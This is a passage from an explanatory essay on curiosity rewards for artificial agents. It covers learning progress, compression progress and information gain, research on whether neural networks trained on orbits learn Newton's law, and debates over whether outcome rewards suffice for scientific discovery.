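Part of the trouble is that progress is hard to measure. The formula tests the agent on an outcome it has just learned from, which makes its predictions look better than they are. For example, suppose a second agent starts out treating every possible bias of coin A as equally likely. After tossing heads once, it raises its probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The formula gives it a reward of log₂((2/3)/(1/2)), about 0.42 bits. But A is fair, so the agent's predictions have become slightly worse, and the expected surprise of its next toss has risen from 1 bit to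 1.08. This agent would correct itself after enough tosses, but a large neural network may go on fitting chance patterns for much longer.

Engineers can reduce this error by testing the agent on new observations, but that takes time. Even the simple version usually requires retraining the world model after every step.

Rewarding learning progress can also lead an agent to abandon a hard problem. Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example of data that look random. A simple statistical learner can't predict the next digit better than chance, although a very short program can compute every digit. An agent with such a learner would make no progress on π and would treat it the same way as coin A. Kepler spent years on the orbit of Mars before he settled on an ellipse, and for much of that time he might have earned very little reward for learning progress.

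### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's broader theory replaces prediction with compression, which means describing data in fewer bits without losing anything. Recording 100 tosses of coin A takes about 100 bits, one for each toss. The record for coin C is "all heads". Once the agent knows which way coin B leans, it can use short codes for likely results and longer codes for unlikely ones. Recording 100 tosses then takes about 47 bits on average, plus one bit to record which side is more likely.

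The reward is the number of bits that the agent saves when it finds a better way to describe its past:

compression progress = *L*(history, old method) − *L*(history, new method),

where *L* is the length of the description in bits. The agent has to test both methods on the same history, since otherwise the two lengths would not be comparable. An agent with 100 tosses of B on record earns about 52 bits in all for working out how the coin leans. It can save nothing on A however long it tries.

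This reward covers the agent's whole history, so the agent can receive it for thinking as well as for observing. In Schmidhuber's design, the agent stores everything it has ever observed. One process chooses the agent's actions while another looks for a shorter description of the stored data. The agent is rewarded whenever the second process finds one. This is closer to how Kepler worked, since he used observations of Mars that Tycho Brahe had made years earlier. But the reward can come long after the action that made it possible, and the agent then has to work out which action that was.

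Schmidhuber uses the theory to separate beauty from interest. On his account, something is beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting only while that description is getting shorter. An agent that stays in the dark can soon predict its data perfectly, while one that watches white noise can never learn to predict it. Both kinds of data are boring because the agent can't find a shorter description of them. Similarly, a song that someone has just heard ten times is boring because it is predictable, and a song in a completely unfamiliar style may be boring because the listener can't predict it.

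Schmidhuber extends this account to painting, jokes and his own grin as he learned to juggle. These examples fit the theory, but so would many others chosen after the fact. He accepts that the theory needs testing, and suggests asking people to rate their enjoyment as they learn to predict a sequence. It would count against the theory if their enjoyment did not peak when their predictions were improving fastest.

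Schmidhuber calls an unusually large gain in compression a "discovery". A short program for Newton's law of gravitation shortens the record of every falling apple, and Einstein's theory shortens it further by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. These examples don't show whether an agent with this reward would arrive at such laws. No general method can find the shortest program for any given data, so the agent could not be sure how much was left to discover. Schmidhuber also considers adding a penalty for computing time, so that saving one bit counts as much as halving the time a program takes. A law that takes centuries to apply would then lose some of its value.

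The main failure of compression progress is that an agent can manufacture data to compress. For example, a device could encrypt a million zeros with a secret key of 128 random bits. The output looks like noise, so the agent has to store it at full length. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the whole output with the key and a short decryption program, which earns it a reward of nearly a million bits. The device can then repeat this with a new key.

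*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) raises data that only look random as a problem for Schmidhuber's claims. An agent could learn how the device that produces such data works and still earn the reward each time, because it cannot guess the next key. This fully satisfies the formula, since the agent has found a hidden regularity it didn't know before, but the agent hasn't learned anything about the world beyond the device.

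### Expected information gain

The fourth reward depends on the agent's beliefs instead of its predictions. The agent lists the possible answers to a question and gives each a probability, and information gain is the distance between these probabilities before and after an observation:

information gain = Σ *p*(answer, after) × log₂ [*p*(answer, after) / *p*(answer, before)],

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. For coin B there are two, that it favours heads and that it favours tails. Both start at 0.5, and one toss moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, so the gain is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The result is the same whichever side comes up. The agent can therefore expect 0.53 bits before it tosses, and can use this figure to choose which coin to toss.

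For an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, a simple equation connects this reward with surprise:

expected surprise = expected information gain + noise.

Noise here is the surprise that would remain if the agent already knew the answer. An agent that knows which side B favours will still mispredict one toss in ten on average, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits per toss.

| | Expected surprise (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
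|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A, every toss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Coin B, first toss | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Coin B, second toss | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Coin B, third toss (average) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Coin C, every toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first toss, A and B are equally surprising, but all of A's surprise is noise, while more than half of B's is information. The information expected from a toss of B falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21 after the first toss, which is the formal counterpart of boredom. Learning which side B favours yields only 1 bit in total, so the reward has to run out.

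If B lands heads and then tails, the two tosses cancel out and leave the agent as uncertain as it was at the start, so the expected gain from the third toss returns to 0.53 bits. If the first two tosses agree, it drops to 0.03 bits. The expected gain falls when the evidence is consistent and rises again when an observation doesn't fit, much as a scientist's interest might.

Information gain has the strongest theoretical support of these rewards. According to a 2011 result by Sun and colleagues, an agent that maximises it over the long run learns how its environment works as quickly as possible. Baldi and Itti called it "Bayesian surprise". Schmidhuber reports that they found it explained some patterns in human gaze better than earlier theories did.

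This gain is usually impossible to compute exactly, because the agent would have to list every possible answer and update the probability of each. That is easy for coin B, which has two possible answers, but nobody can list every possible theory of the planets. Programs therefore have to approximate the gain or consider only a small set of hypotheses that somebody chose in advance.

The result also depends on what the beliefs are about. Belikov points out that a fair die can yield an information reward on every throw. If the agent's question is "Which face is up now?", each throw answers it completely and gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Coin A would likewise yield 1 bit per toss. The table shows zero for A because it counts only beliefs about a lasting fact, the coin's bias. Outside such examples, it is less obvious which facts are lasting. A meteorologist needs to know about today's clouds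 as well as the laws that govern clouds, and an agent rewarded for learning about each day's clouds would always have new ones to learn about.

Belikov calls this "camping on a toy", and thinks that every reward based on information is open to it and that better agents probably won't solve it. He proposes making camping expensive. Each action would use up energy, and an agent low on energy would lose control of its movements, so it would have to leave the toy to find food. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, puts the expense into the reward itself:

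total reward = learning progress − the costs of observing, acting, computing and remembering.

Even with a penalty of only 0.1 bits of information gain per toss, the agent would sensibly stop after tossing coin B twice, unless the two tosses disagreed. But a penalty would not help with the die, which yields 2.58 bits on every throw. Belikov's scarce food would at least interrupt the throwing, though the agent could resume after eating. Both papers are research proposals, and neither specifies what an agent should do instead of throwing the die.

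### Learning progress without retraining

Language models can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. It might also reduce the computation these rewards require. If a world model could learn this way, an agent could measure its progress without retraining the model.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, worked out when this is possible. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and trained a small predictor from scratch for each environment. They trained it on many simulated examples in which the agent acted at random, then froze it and used its predictions to calculate rewards for a second network, which chose the agent's actions.

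Their new reward asks how much an observation helps with predicting everything that comes later. The predictor goes through the sequence twice, once with the observation and once with it hidden, and the reward is

Σ [log₂ *p*(later observation, with this one) − log₂ *p*(later observation, without this one)],

summed over all the later observations in the run. For coin B, the first toss earns 0.32 bits on average if there is only one more toss to come and 0.41 if there are two. The figure rises towards 0.53, the true information gain, as the run gets longer. The older learning-progress formula gave 0.71, which is too high. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that this holds generally when trials are independent. The new reward then never exceeds the expected information gain, and the older one never falls below it.

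The method fails when each outcome is partly random and also depends on the one before. Suppose a fourth coin, D, lands on the same side as its previous toss 90% of the time, and the agent already knows this, so it has nothing left to learn about D. Seeing each toss still helps it predict the next one, so the new reward stays at about 0.21 bits for every toss except the last. Coin D is therefore another noisy television, though it gives less reward per toss than coin A gave the agent that sought surprise.

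Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward computed from a finite number of such a predictor's probabilities can match the information gain in every environment of this kind, so no adjustment can remove this error altogether. The older learning-progress formula does no better, because a frozen predictor cannot compute it in these environments.

The condition matters for science. A chemist who starts each trial with a fresh sample is running independent experiments, so the new reward should suit this kind of work well. An ecologist who adds fish to a pond changes the pond, so next month's observations will depend on this month's. The pond is also full of random events, and an agent studying it could earn reward for watching them.

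All three of the study's experiments used independent trials. In the first, the agent chose where to measure an unknown surface, and some areas gave much noisier readings than others. Agents rewarded for surprise went to the noisy areas and learned less about the surface than agents that measured at random. During training, the surprise-rewarded agents' knowledge declined while their reward rose. Agents rewarded for either version of learning progress learned as much as agents rewarded directly for knowing the surface.

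The second experiment used Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a secret code from the feedback on each guess. Surprise did nearly as well as any other reward in the ordinary game. The researchers then made the feedback unreliable by giving each game one "evil" colour, which the game replaced with a random colour in any guess before working out the feedback. The identity of the evil colour was hidden from both the agent and the predictor. Agents rewarded for surprise now did worse than random guessing, but agents rewarded for either version of learning progress still did well. The third experiment, in which agents mixed stones and potions to discover the rules of a simulated alchemy, gave similar results, and the new reward did best when there was noise.

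These results about rewards are clear, but they come from small worlds. Before the agents began to explore, their predictors had already been trained on many surfaces, codes or sets of rules of the right type, so the agents only had to find out which one they were facing. A scientist often doesn't know what type of thing there is to find. An existing language model would have much broader knowledge, but Elmoznino and colleagues warn that its probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and the errors would carry over into a reward computed from them. In-context learning also slows down as the input gets longer, and the input's length is limited, which would make it difficult for an agent to work on one subject for years.

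### What the agent can see and what it already believes

All of these formulas need a world model, so the reward for the same event can differ between agents. The agent that knows coin A is fair expects no information about its bias from tossing it. An agent that treats every bias as equally likely expects 0.28 bits from the first toss, and both expectations are correct given what each agent knows.

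The designers decide what the agent believes at the start and what it can observe. Csaky argues that an agent can be curious only about what it can sense, understand and act upon, and notes that a person living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. Similarly, an agent without a telescope cannot be rewarded for learning about the moons of Jupiter through observation. Csaky expects such an agent to seek better instruments if they would speed up its learning, in which case its curiosity could grow with its abilities. But the agent would have to predict that a telescope was worth building before it had seen anything through one.

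A harder problem is that the formulas don't measure importance. Counting the pebbles on a beach to find out whether their number is odd or even yields 1 bit of information, as does an experiment that decides between two equally likely theories of gravity. An agent that maximises information gain would have no reason to prefer the experiment, and would choose the pebbles if counting them took fewer resources.

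Compression progress does better on this example, because the right theory of gravity lets the agent shorten its records of planets, moons and falling apples, while knowing the number of pebbles doesn't help it compress anything else. But how many bits the agent saves depends on how much data of each kind it has. One photograph of patterned wallpaper can contain more than 20 million bits, and the agent can save most of them by noticing that the pattern repeats. Tycho's observations of Mars would take up far less space, so an agent could get more reward for noticing the wallpaper's pattern than for discovering Kepler's ellipse.

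## Would a curious agent construct laws of nature?

An agent rewarded for compression might study wallpaper rather than Mars, but the same reward could lead it to laws of nature once it has the right data, because a law stores many observations in few bits. Schmidhuber describes the history of physics as a search for laws that each describe a small part of the world more briefly than the best earlier law did. He adds that a short description of the past usually captures a regularity that continues, so it should also help with prediction. If he is right, a curious agent could find laws without being told what a law is.

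### Kepler's third law in bits

Suppose an agent has recorded the distances and orbital periods of the six planets Kepler knew, from Mercury to Saturn. It stores each period to the nearest 0.1% and allows for values between 0.1 and 100 years. That range contains about 7,000 distinguishable values, so each period takes 13 bits (2¹³ = 8,192) and all six take 78 bits.

The agent could instead store Kepler's third law, *P* × *P* = *a* × *a* × *a*, with the period *P* in years and the distance *a* in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. If the agent writes formulas in a language of 16 symbols, each symbol takes 4 bits, so the nine symbols of this formula take 36. The agent can use the formula to predict each planet's period from its distance. On modern measurements, all six predictions are within about 0.05% of the true period, so the agent only has to record whether the true value is the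 predicted one, the next one up or the next one down, which takes 2 bits per planet. The total is 36 + 12 = 48 bits, 30 fewer than before.

For *n* bodies,

saving = 13*n* − (36 + 2*n*) = 11*n* − 36 bits.

| Bodies | Periods stored separately (bits) | Formula plus corrections (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 42 | −3 |
| 6 | 78 | 48 | 30 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 236 | 1,064 |
| 1,000 | 13,000 | 2,036 | 10,964 |

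With only three planets, storing the formula takes more bits than it saves. Each additional body saves another 11 bits while the formula stays the same length, so the reward is greater for statements that cover many cases. The formula can also save bits on new data. The four moons that Galileo found around Jupiter obey the same law with a different constant. Storing that constant takes about 13 bits, and the law then saves 44 bits on the four periods.

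The corrections are useful too. Jupiter's period is about 0.05% shorter than the formula predicts, mostly because Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and Kepler's law ignores the planet's mass. Newton's version includes it: *P*² × (1 + *m*) = *a*³, where *m* is the planet's mass as a fraction of the Sun's. An agent that measured periods ten times more precisely would have to store a larger correction for Jupiter, and could earn more reward by explaining it.

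This calculation assumes that the agent needs the distances for some other purpose, so it leaves them out of the total for both methods. It also assumes that the agent's language already has symbols for multiplication, for a planet's period and for its distance from the Sun. An agent that had seen only points of light would have to construct the symbols for period and distance. The agent must also find the formula. There are 2³⁶ strings of nine symbols, or about 69 billion, and a computer could try them all. There are more than 10²⁴ strings of 20 symbols, so a search for a longer law would need some guidance.

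### A network that predicts orbits

An agent can also predict the positions of planets well without having a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

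In Newton's theory, how bodies move next depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the system's state. If the network had learned this theory, it should have been quick to learn other quantities that depend on the same state. Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the network (training it further) on 100 small sets of examples, each giving values of a different quantity calculated from the state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

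They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives this as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out which law the network's answers followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of the planet's mass, and distance did not appear at all. When they gave the true states to a simple comparison program and ran the same search on its answers, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

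A smaller test used three leading language models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that those ten values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor, although their training data certainly included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

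Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason for the failure. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. Training a network to predict the next move does not require it to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

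All this counts against prediction as a route to laws more than it counts against compression. A full description of the data has two parts:

total length = length of the theory + length of the data, given the theory.

Training on prediction shortens only the second part, so the network could be as large as its designers liked. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes about 1.7 billion bits, while Newton's theory would fit in a short program. A reward for compression would count those bits against the network.

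It might not count them heavily enough, though. The training data contained 20 billion coordinates, which take about 13 bits each, or 260 billion bits. An agent with a network that predicted the coordinates perfectly would already have saved more than 99% of those bits. Replacing the network with Newton's theory would save less than 1% more. The reward would still favour the law, but the agent would have collected nearly all of the reward before finding it.

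### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the network's failure to the way its coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the network treated the symbols for neighbouring bins as no more similar than those for distant ones, and it never fully learned their order. Its representation of space therefore remained imprecise, which made it hard to work out the distances on which gravity depends.

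Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding small random errors to the past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. These networks predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how much of the past they were given.

With 100 past positions, a network's internal activity encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost exactly, and the force only roughly. This is Kepler's approach, in which the network fits an ellipse to the past and continues along it. With just two past positions, the network encoded the force almost exactly and the ellipse only roughly. A standard approximation for short time steps shows why two positions are enough:

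next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

With only the first two terms, the planet's predicted motion is a straight line at constant speed. To predict more accurately, the network needs the acceleration, which for a given star depends only on the planet's position.

The networks that fitted ellipses made better predictions over long periods because noise affected them less. An agent that wanted only to predict these orbits, and could choose how much of the past to use, would therefore have chosen the long record and would not have needed forces. Liu and colleagues produced a Newtonian network by withholding information, and they knew how much to withhold because they already knew Newton's theory.

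But an ellipse does not fit the path of a comet that passes the Sun once and never returns, or the orbits of two planets that disturb each other. Newton's theory covers both. An agent trying to compress its history would have a much stronger reason to adopt forces if that history contained many kinds of motion.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute the original finding, arguing that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the network could lose what it had learned about other cases. Internò and colleagues instead froze the network and trained a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

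They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data. Its estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A similar probe given only the raw positions reached 0.45, so some of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave a formula with an inverse-square term, as in Newton's law, plus a term that is not in the law.

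Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. None of the networks that Internò and colleagues trained on a simulated supernova learned to predict it well, and a probe recovered little information about the gas's energy from them. Yet after fine-tuning, their estimates of the energy had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values.

Both groups could be right about the orbits, because the network may contain information about force without using it when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues had warned that a probe cannot show which information a network uses. More importantly for an artificial scientist, the researchers had to train the probe on the true forces, so they had to know about force before they could find it in the network. Liu and colleagues accept the same limit on their result. Their network computes forces but does not produce Newton's equations, and they think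 a second system would have to search its internal activity for simple relationships.

### Concepts that pay off late

None of Kepler's instruments recorded force, and a curious agent would have to invent such a concept for itself. Schmidhuber expects this to happen as a by-product of compression. For example, the Sun comes up every day, so an agent can save bits by creating an internal symbol for daylight and reusing it. Within days, that symbol saves more bits than it uses, but a concept that belongs to a new law may use extra bits for years before it saves any.

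In the Kepler example, the agent already had the concept of distance from the Sun. Suppose it has to construct this concept first, and that this takes another 60 bits. With six planets, the law now makes the agent's records 30 bits longer instead of 30 bits shorter, and it doesn't shorten them until the agent knows of nine bodies. An agent that kept only ideas that immediately shortened its records would discard this one.

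When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, his system predicted the planets' positions about as well as Ptolemy's had, and it still needed circles moving on circles. Predictions improved greatly only after Kepler introduced ellipses in 1609. During those 66 years, an agent rewarded for better predictions would have gained almost nothing by switching to the Copernican system. But that system determined each planet's distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's, which Ptolemy's did not, and Kepler needed those distances for his third law.

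Schmidhuber's agent tries to maximise its future reward, so in principle it could accept less reward now for more later. But it would have to expect the later reward before it knew the law that would use the concept. Keeping several rival theories would be more practical, since the agent could go on developing one that did not yet earn a reward. It would still need a way to choose which of the many unrewarded theories to keep.

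Engineers could supply the concepts, but Bennett and Maruyama doubt that a fixed set of symbols chosen by people could express the explanations we want from an artificial scientist. They think useful symbols have to form while the agent is solving a problem, because the distinctions worth making depend on the problem.

### Added or multiplied

Bennett and Maruyama also describe a task in which even a perfect compressor would be stuck if it could only watch. The agent sees pairs of numbers, each with one correct answer. Sometimes the answer is the sum of the two numbers and sometimes it is the product, and a fair coin decided which one the agent would see. They use binary numbers, but ordinary ones work just as well:

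| Pair | Answer shown | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | sum |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | product |
| 4 and 6 | 24 | product |
| 1 and 9 | 10 | sum |

Both the sum and the product are correct answers for every pair, so for 3 and 5 the agent could have answered either 8 or 15. But the examples fit another theory equally well, that each pair has only one correct answer, which is the sum for some pairs and the product for others.

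The agent cannot use compression to choose between these theories. It needs one bit per example under either theory, to record how the coin landed under the true one or which rule the pair follows under the false one. Both descriptions also contain the same two rules, so they are equally long. More examples don't help, because both theories predict that about half of the new pairs will show a sum. Watching will show the agent which theory is true only if a pair happens to come up again with its other answer.

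The agent can find out which theory is true with one experiment, by answering 15 for 3 and 5 and seeing whether that is also correct. If it initially considers the two theories equally likely, this experiment gives it exactly 1 bit of information about which is true, while watching another new pair gives it none. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore choose the experiment, as long as it was considering both theories.

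Neither of the approaches that Bennett and Maruyama examine would find the truth from the examples alone. The Apperception Engine, a program that searches for universal rules behind sequences of observations, fails because no single rule gives all the answers shown. Under Bennett's own theory, an agent looks for the least specific rules that reproduce the examples. It finds both addition and multiplication, but ties each to the particular pairs where it saw that operation.

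The orbits in Vafa and colleagues' study similarly reveal almost nothing about the planets' masses, because a light planet and a heavier one that start from the same place with the same velocity follow almost the same path around a star. Newton's formula for the force includes the planet's mass, so to compensate, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true values of the force from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and its results were no better. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the network's failure.

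### Programs that have found laws

Programmers gave the 1970s program BACON both its columns of numbers and its goal. Later "AI physicist" systems can extract formulas from much messier data, but Liu and colleagues point out that they usually contain strong assumptions about the answer, for example that the equation has few terms or that the physical system has certain symmetries. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 system by Lemos and colleagues that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion, including the concept of force, into the network, so it only had to learn how force depends on mass and distance.

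Internò and colleagues also used their probe to derive formulas from simulated gases. In a turbulent layer of gas, the true energy per unit volume is 1.5 times the pressure, and the derived formula gave 1.48 times. For a simulated red supergiant star, the formula was 1.45 times the pressure plus a term for the movement of the gas. The networks had learned only to predict how the gas would change, but the researchers chose energy as the quantity to explain, supplied its true values to train the probe, and limited the search to basic arithmetic on a list of physical variables with matching units.

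Unlike these systems, *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) chooses its own observations. It has three parts. A language model predicts what will happen next in a simulated world, using a list of written hypotheses in its prompt. A second copy of the model proposes changes to the list, and the system usually keeps those that make the latest observations more probable. A small neural network explores the world and receives an intrinsic reward for finding events that the hypotheses explain badly.

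The simulated world is a room in a text game. Water makes seeds grow into plants, a baby small herbivore needs one plant to grow, and a baby large herbivore needs two. Levy and colleagues ran the system for 400 rounds and then counted how often the true outcome was among the language model's three most likely predictions.

| How the system gathered observations | Plant grows | Small herbivore grows | Large herbivore grows |
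|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for learning progress | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for learning progress within each type of event | 40% | 2% | 8% |
| Reward for surprise | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Fixed program that matched the mix of events in the test | 94% | 25% | 46% |

Curiosity clearly helped, although results varied widely between runs and the test contained only three cases of a large herbivore growing. Rewarding surprise worked better than rewarding learning progress, the opposite of what happens near a noisy television. Levy and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's wording. The important events take longer sentences to describe, so a language model assigns them lower probability, and an agent rewarded for surprise seeks them out. They do not expect this to hold in more complex worlds.

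The hypotheses were not much like laws. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the observations, the system's accuracy on all three kinds of growth fell to zero, while a copy of the language model fine-tuned directly on observations from the original game still got 7%, 21% and 67%. Many of the hypotheses quoted particular events from the game instead of stating a general rule. Nothing discouraged this, because the system scored hypotheses only by how well they predicted, with no penalty for length. Levy and colleagues suggest that a preference for short hypotheses might produce more abstract ones. Their aim was to improve the model's predictions, and they did not require the theories to be correct.

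People supplied the room, the names of the objects, the goal of prediction and, for one version of the reward, the types of event. The language model's concepts came from its earlier training on text, which included writing about seeds and water.

*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such background knowledge matters. The benchmark contains 97 physics problems, each with a hidden equation. A language model chooses values for the input variables, sees the resulting output and tries to work out the equation. It can run up to 100 experiments, but can check a proposed equation against the true one only once. At the first of four difficulty levels, the model receives a full description of the physical situation and every variable. Level 2 removes the description of the situation, level 3 also removes the descriptions of the variables, and level 4 also replaces the variables'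 names with labels such as "var_1".

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

The equations are the same in every column, so the difference comes from what the models were told. At level 1, a model can often derive the equation from textbook physics, with little need for experiments. At level 4, it has to find the equation mainly by experiment, and each model solved only about half as many problems as at level 1. Below level 1, no model solved a problem with ten or more variables. Claude had a much lower limit on how much text it could produce, so its scores can't be fairly compared with the others. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

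Gemini and o4-mini ran more experiments when they had less information. In the problems they solved, Gemini averaged about 11 experiments at level 1 and o4-mini about 7, while both averaged about 20 at level 4. More information did not always help, since the models solved some problems at level 3 or 4 that they failed at level 1 or 2.

Chen and colleagues gave the models instructions and no reward for curiosity, so their results concern the ability to find laws, not the desire to. Even at level 4, people had decided which quantities a model could vary and which one it should explain. They had also guaranteed that a single equation connected these quantities, and the program that checked the model's proposal already contained the answer.

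## Can rewards for outcomes replace the goal of understanding?

People can often verify the answer to a research question even when nobody knew it beforehand. They can check whether a proof follows from its axioms or test whether a new alloy bears a load. Engineers could therefore give an agent an outcome reward, which is a reward for results that pass such checks, without trying to make it curious. If producing those results requires understanding, the agent might acquire it along the way.

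### The case for paying for results

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed the general version of this idea. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel whose reward is a full stomach has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Perception, memory and deception don't need separate rewards, because a squirrel without them would go hungry.

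"Reward Is Enough" uses as its main example AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had developed separate methods for openings, tactics and endgames in Go, and had trouble fitting them together. AlphaZero developed all of these skills from one reward and also discovered new opening sequences.

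Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter in a rich enough world. They imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many pebbles, the agent might have to learn how waves and tides move them, invent machinery and persuade people to help. On this view, almost any ambitious goal could lead an agent to do some science.

Human science already relies partly on rewards for results. Universities hire people who have published, funders renew grants that produced results, and the priority rule credits whoever makes a discovery first. None of these institutions measures how much a scientist wants to understand.

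In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that rewards for results could take machines beyond what human experts know. If an expert rates a proposed experiment before anyone has run it, the agent can never learn that an experiment the expert disliked would have worked. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens afterwards. The reward might depend on measured carbon dioxide for an agent meant to slow global warming, or on a material's strength in a simulator for an agent that designs materials.

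They give the example of an agent that learns only to match the expert answers of its day. Five thousand years ago it might have explained physical events by spirits, and 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People changed their way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, but an agent that only matched experts would have had no reason to test them.

AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, shows how much rewards for outcomes can achieve in mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. According to Silver and Sutton, it was the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

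A person still sets the goal in this scheme. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad aim, such as getting fitter, and a neural network could choose which measurements to reward. The network would correct its choice based on how satisfied the user later was. This would work less well in the search for a new law of nature, because the user may not know for decades whether to be satisfied.

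### Understanding as a by-product

The pebble collector would learn about tides only as far as that helped it collect pebbles. It would need to know when the water will be low, and it could get that from a good tide table. It would have a reason to look for a theory of gravitation only if the theory helped it collect more additional pebbles than it could have gathered on the beach in the time it spent searching.

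Scientists are poor evidence that payment alone would be enough, since many of them were curious before anyone paid them. In Sauermann and Cohen's survey, the most inventive people valued challenge and independence as well as income. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that the typical innovator can expect almost no reward, or even a small loss, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. Glukhov thinks no single reward function could include all of innovators' reasons for carrying on. This is a better objection to a theory of human behaviour than to a plan for building machines, since an engineer can make the reward for a discovery as large as necessary.

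Bennett and Maruyama raise a difficulty that a larger reward would not remove. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every program that could have produced its observations, favouring shorter ones, and acts to obtain the most reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, and even a good approximation would explain its discoveries to people only if its reward function required this. Bennett and Maruyama doubt that writing a function to guarantee such complex behaviour is any easier than building a generally intelligent machine. An explanation has to suit its audience, so the function would need to measure what the audience had understood.

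Silver and colleagues offer a possible answer. They expect language to develop without a reward of its own, because an agent that can influence others by speaking will obtain more reward than one that can't. An agent that needs a laboratory's help therefore has a reason to explain its plans. But the agent benefits from the help whether or not its listeners understand. Bennett and Maruyama wanted a guarantee, and on this argument the agent only sometimes has an incentive to make itself understood.

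### What a single number can express

A separate objection is that some goals can't be turned into rewards. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who knows only the rewards she gives him. Alice can define her task as a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, or a ranking of possible sequences of events.

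Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the agent's latest situation and action. They proved that each of the three types of task they considered includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". The same problem could arise in a laboratory. Suppose an agent measures a sample in the morning and again in the evening, and can use instrument A or instrument B each time. The two readings are comparable only if it uses the same instrument twice. If AB means A in the morning and B in the evening, then any Markov reward satisfies

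reward(AA) + reward(BB) = reward(AB) + reward(BA),

because each side adds up the same four numbers, a morning reward and an evening reward for each instrument. If AA and BB each earn 2, then AB and BA must also earn 2 on average. At least one of the wrong plans is therefore as good as the right ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

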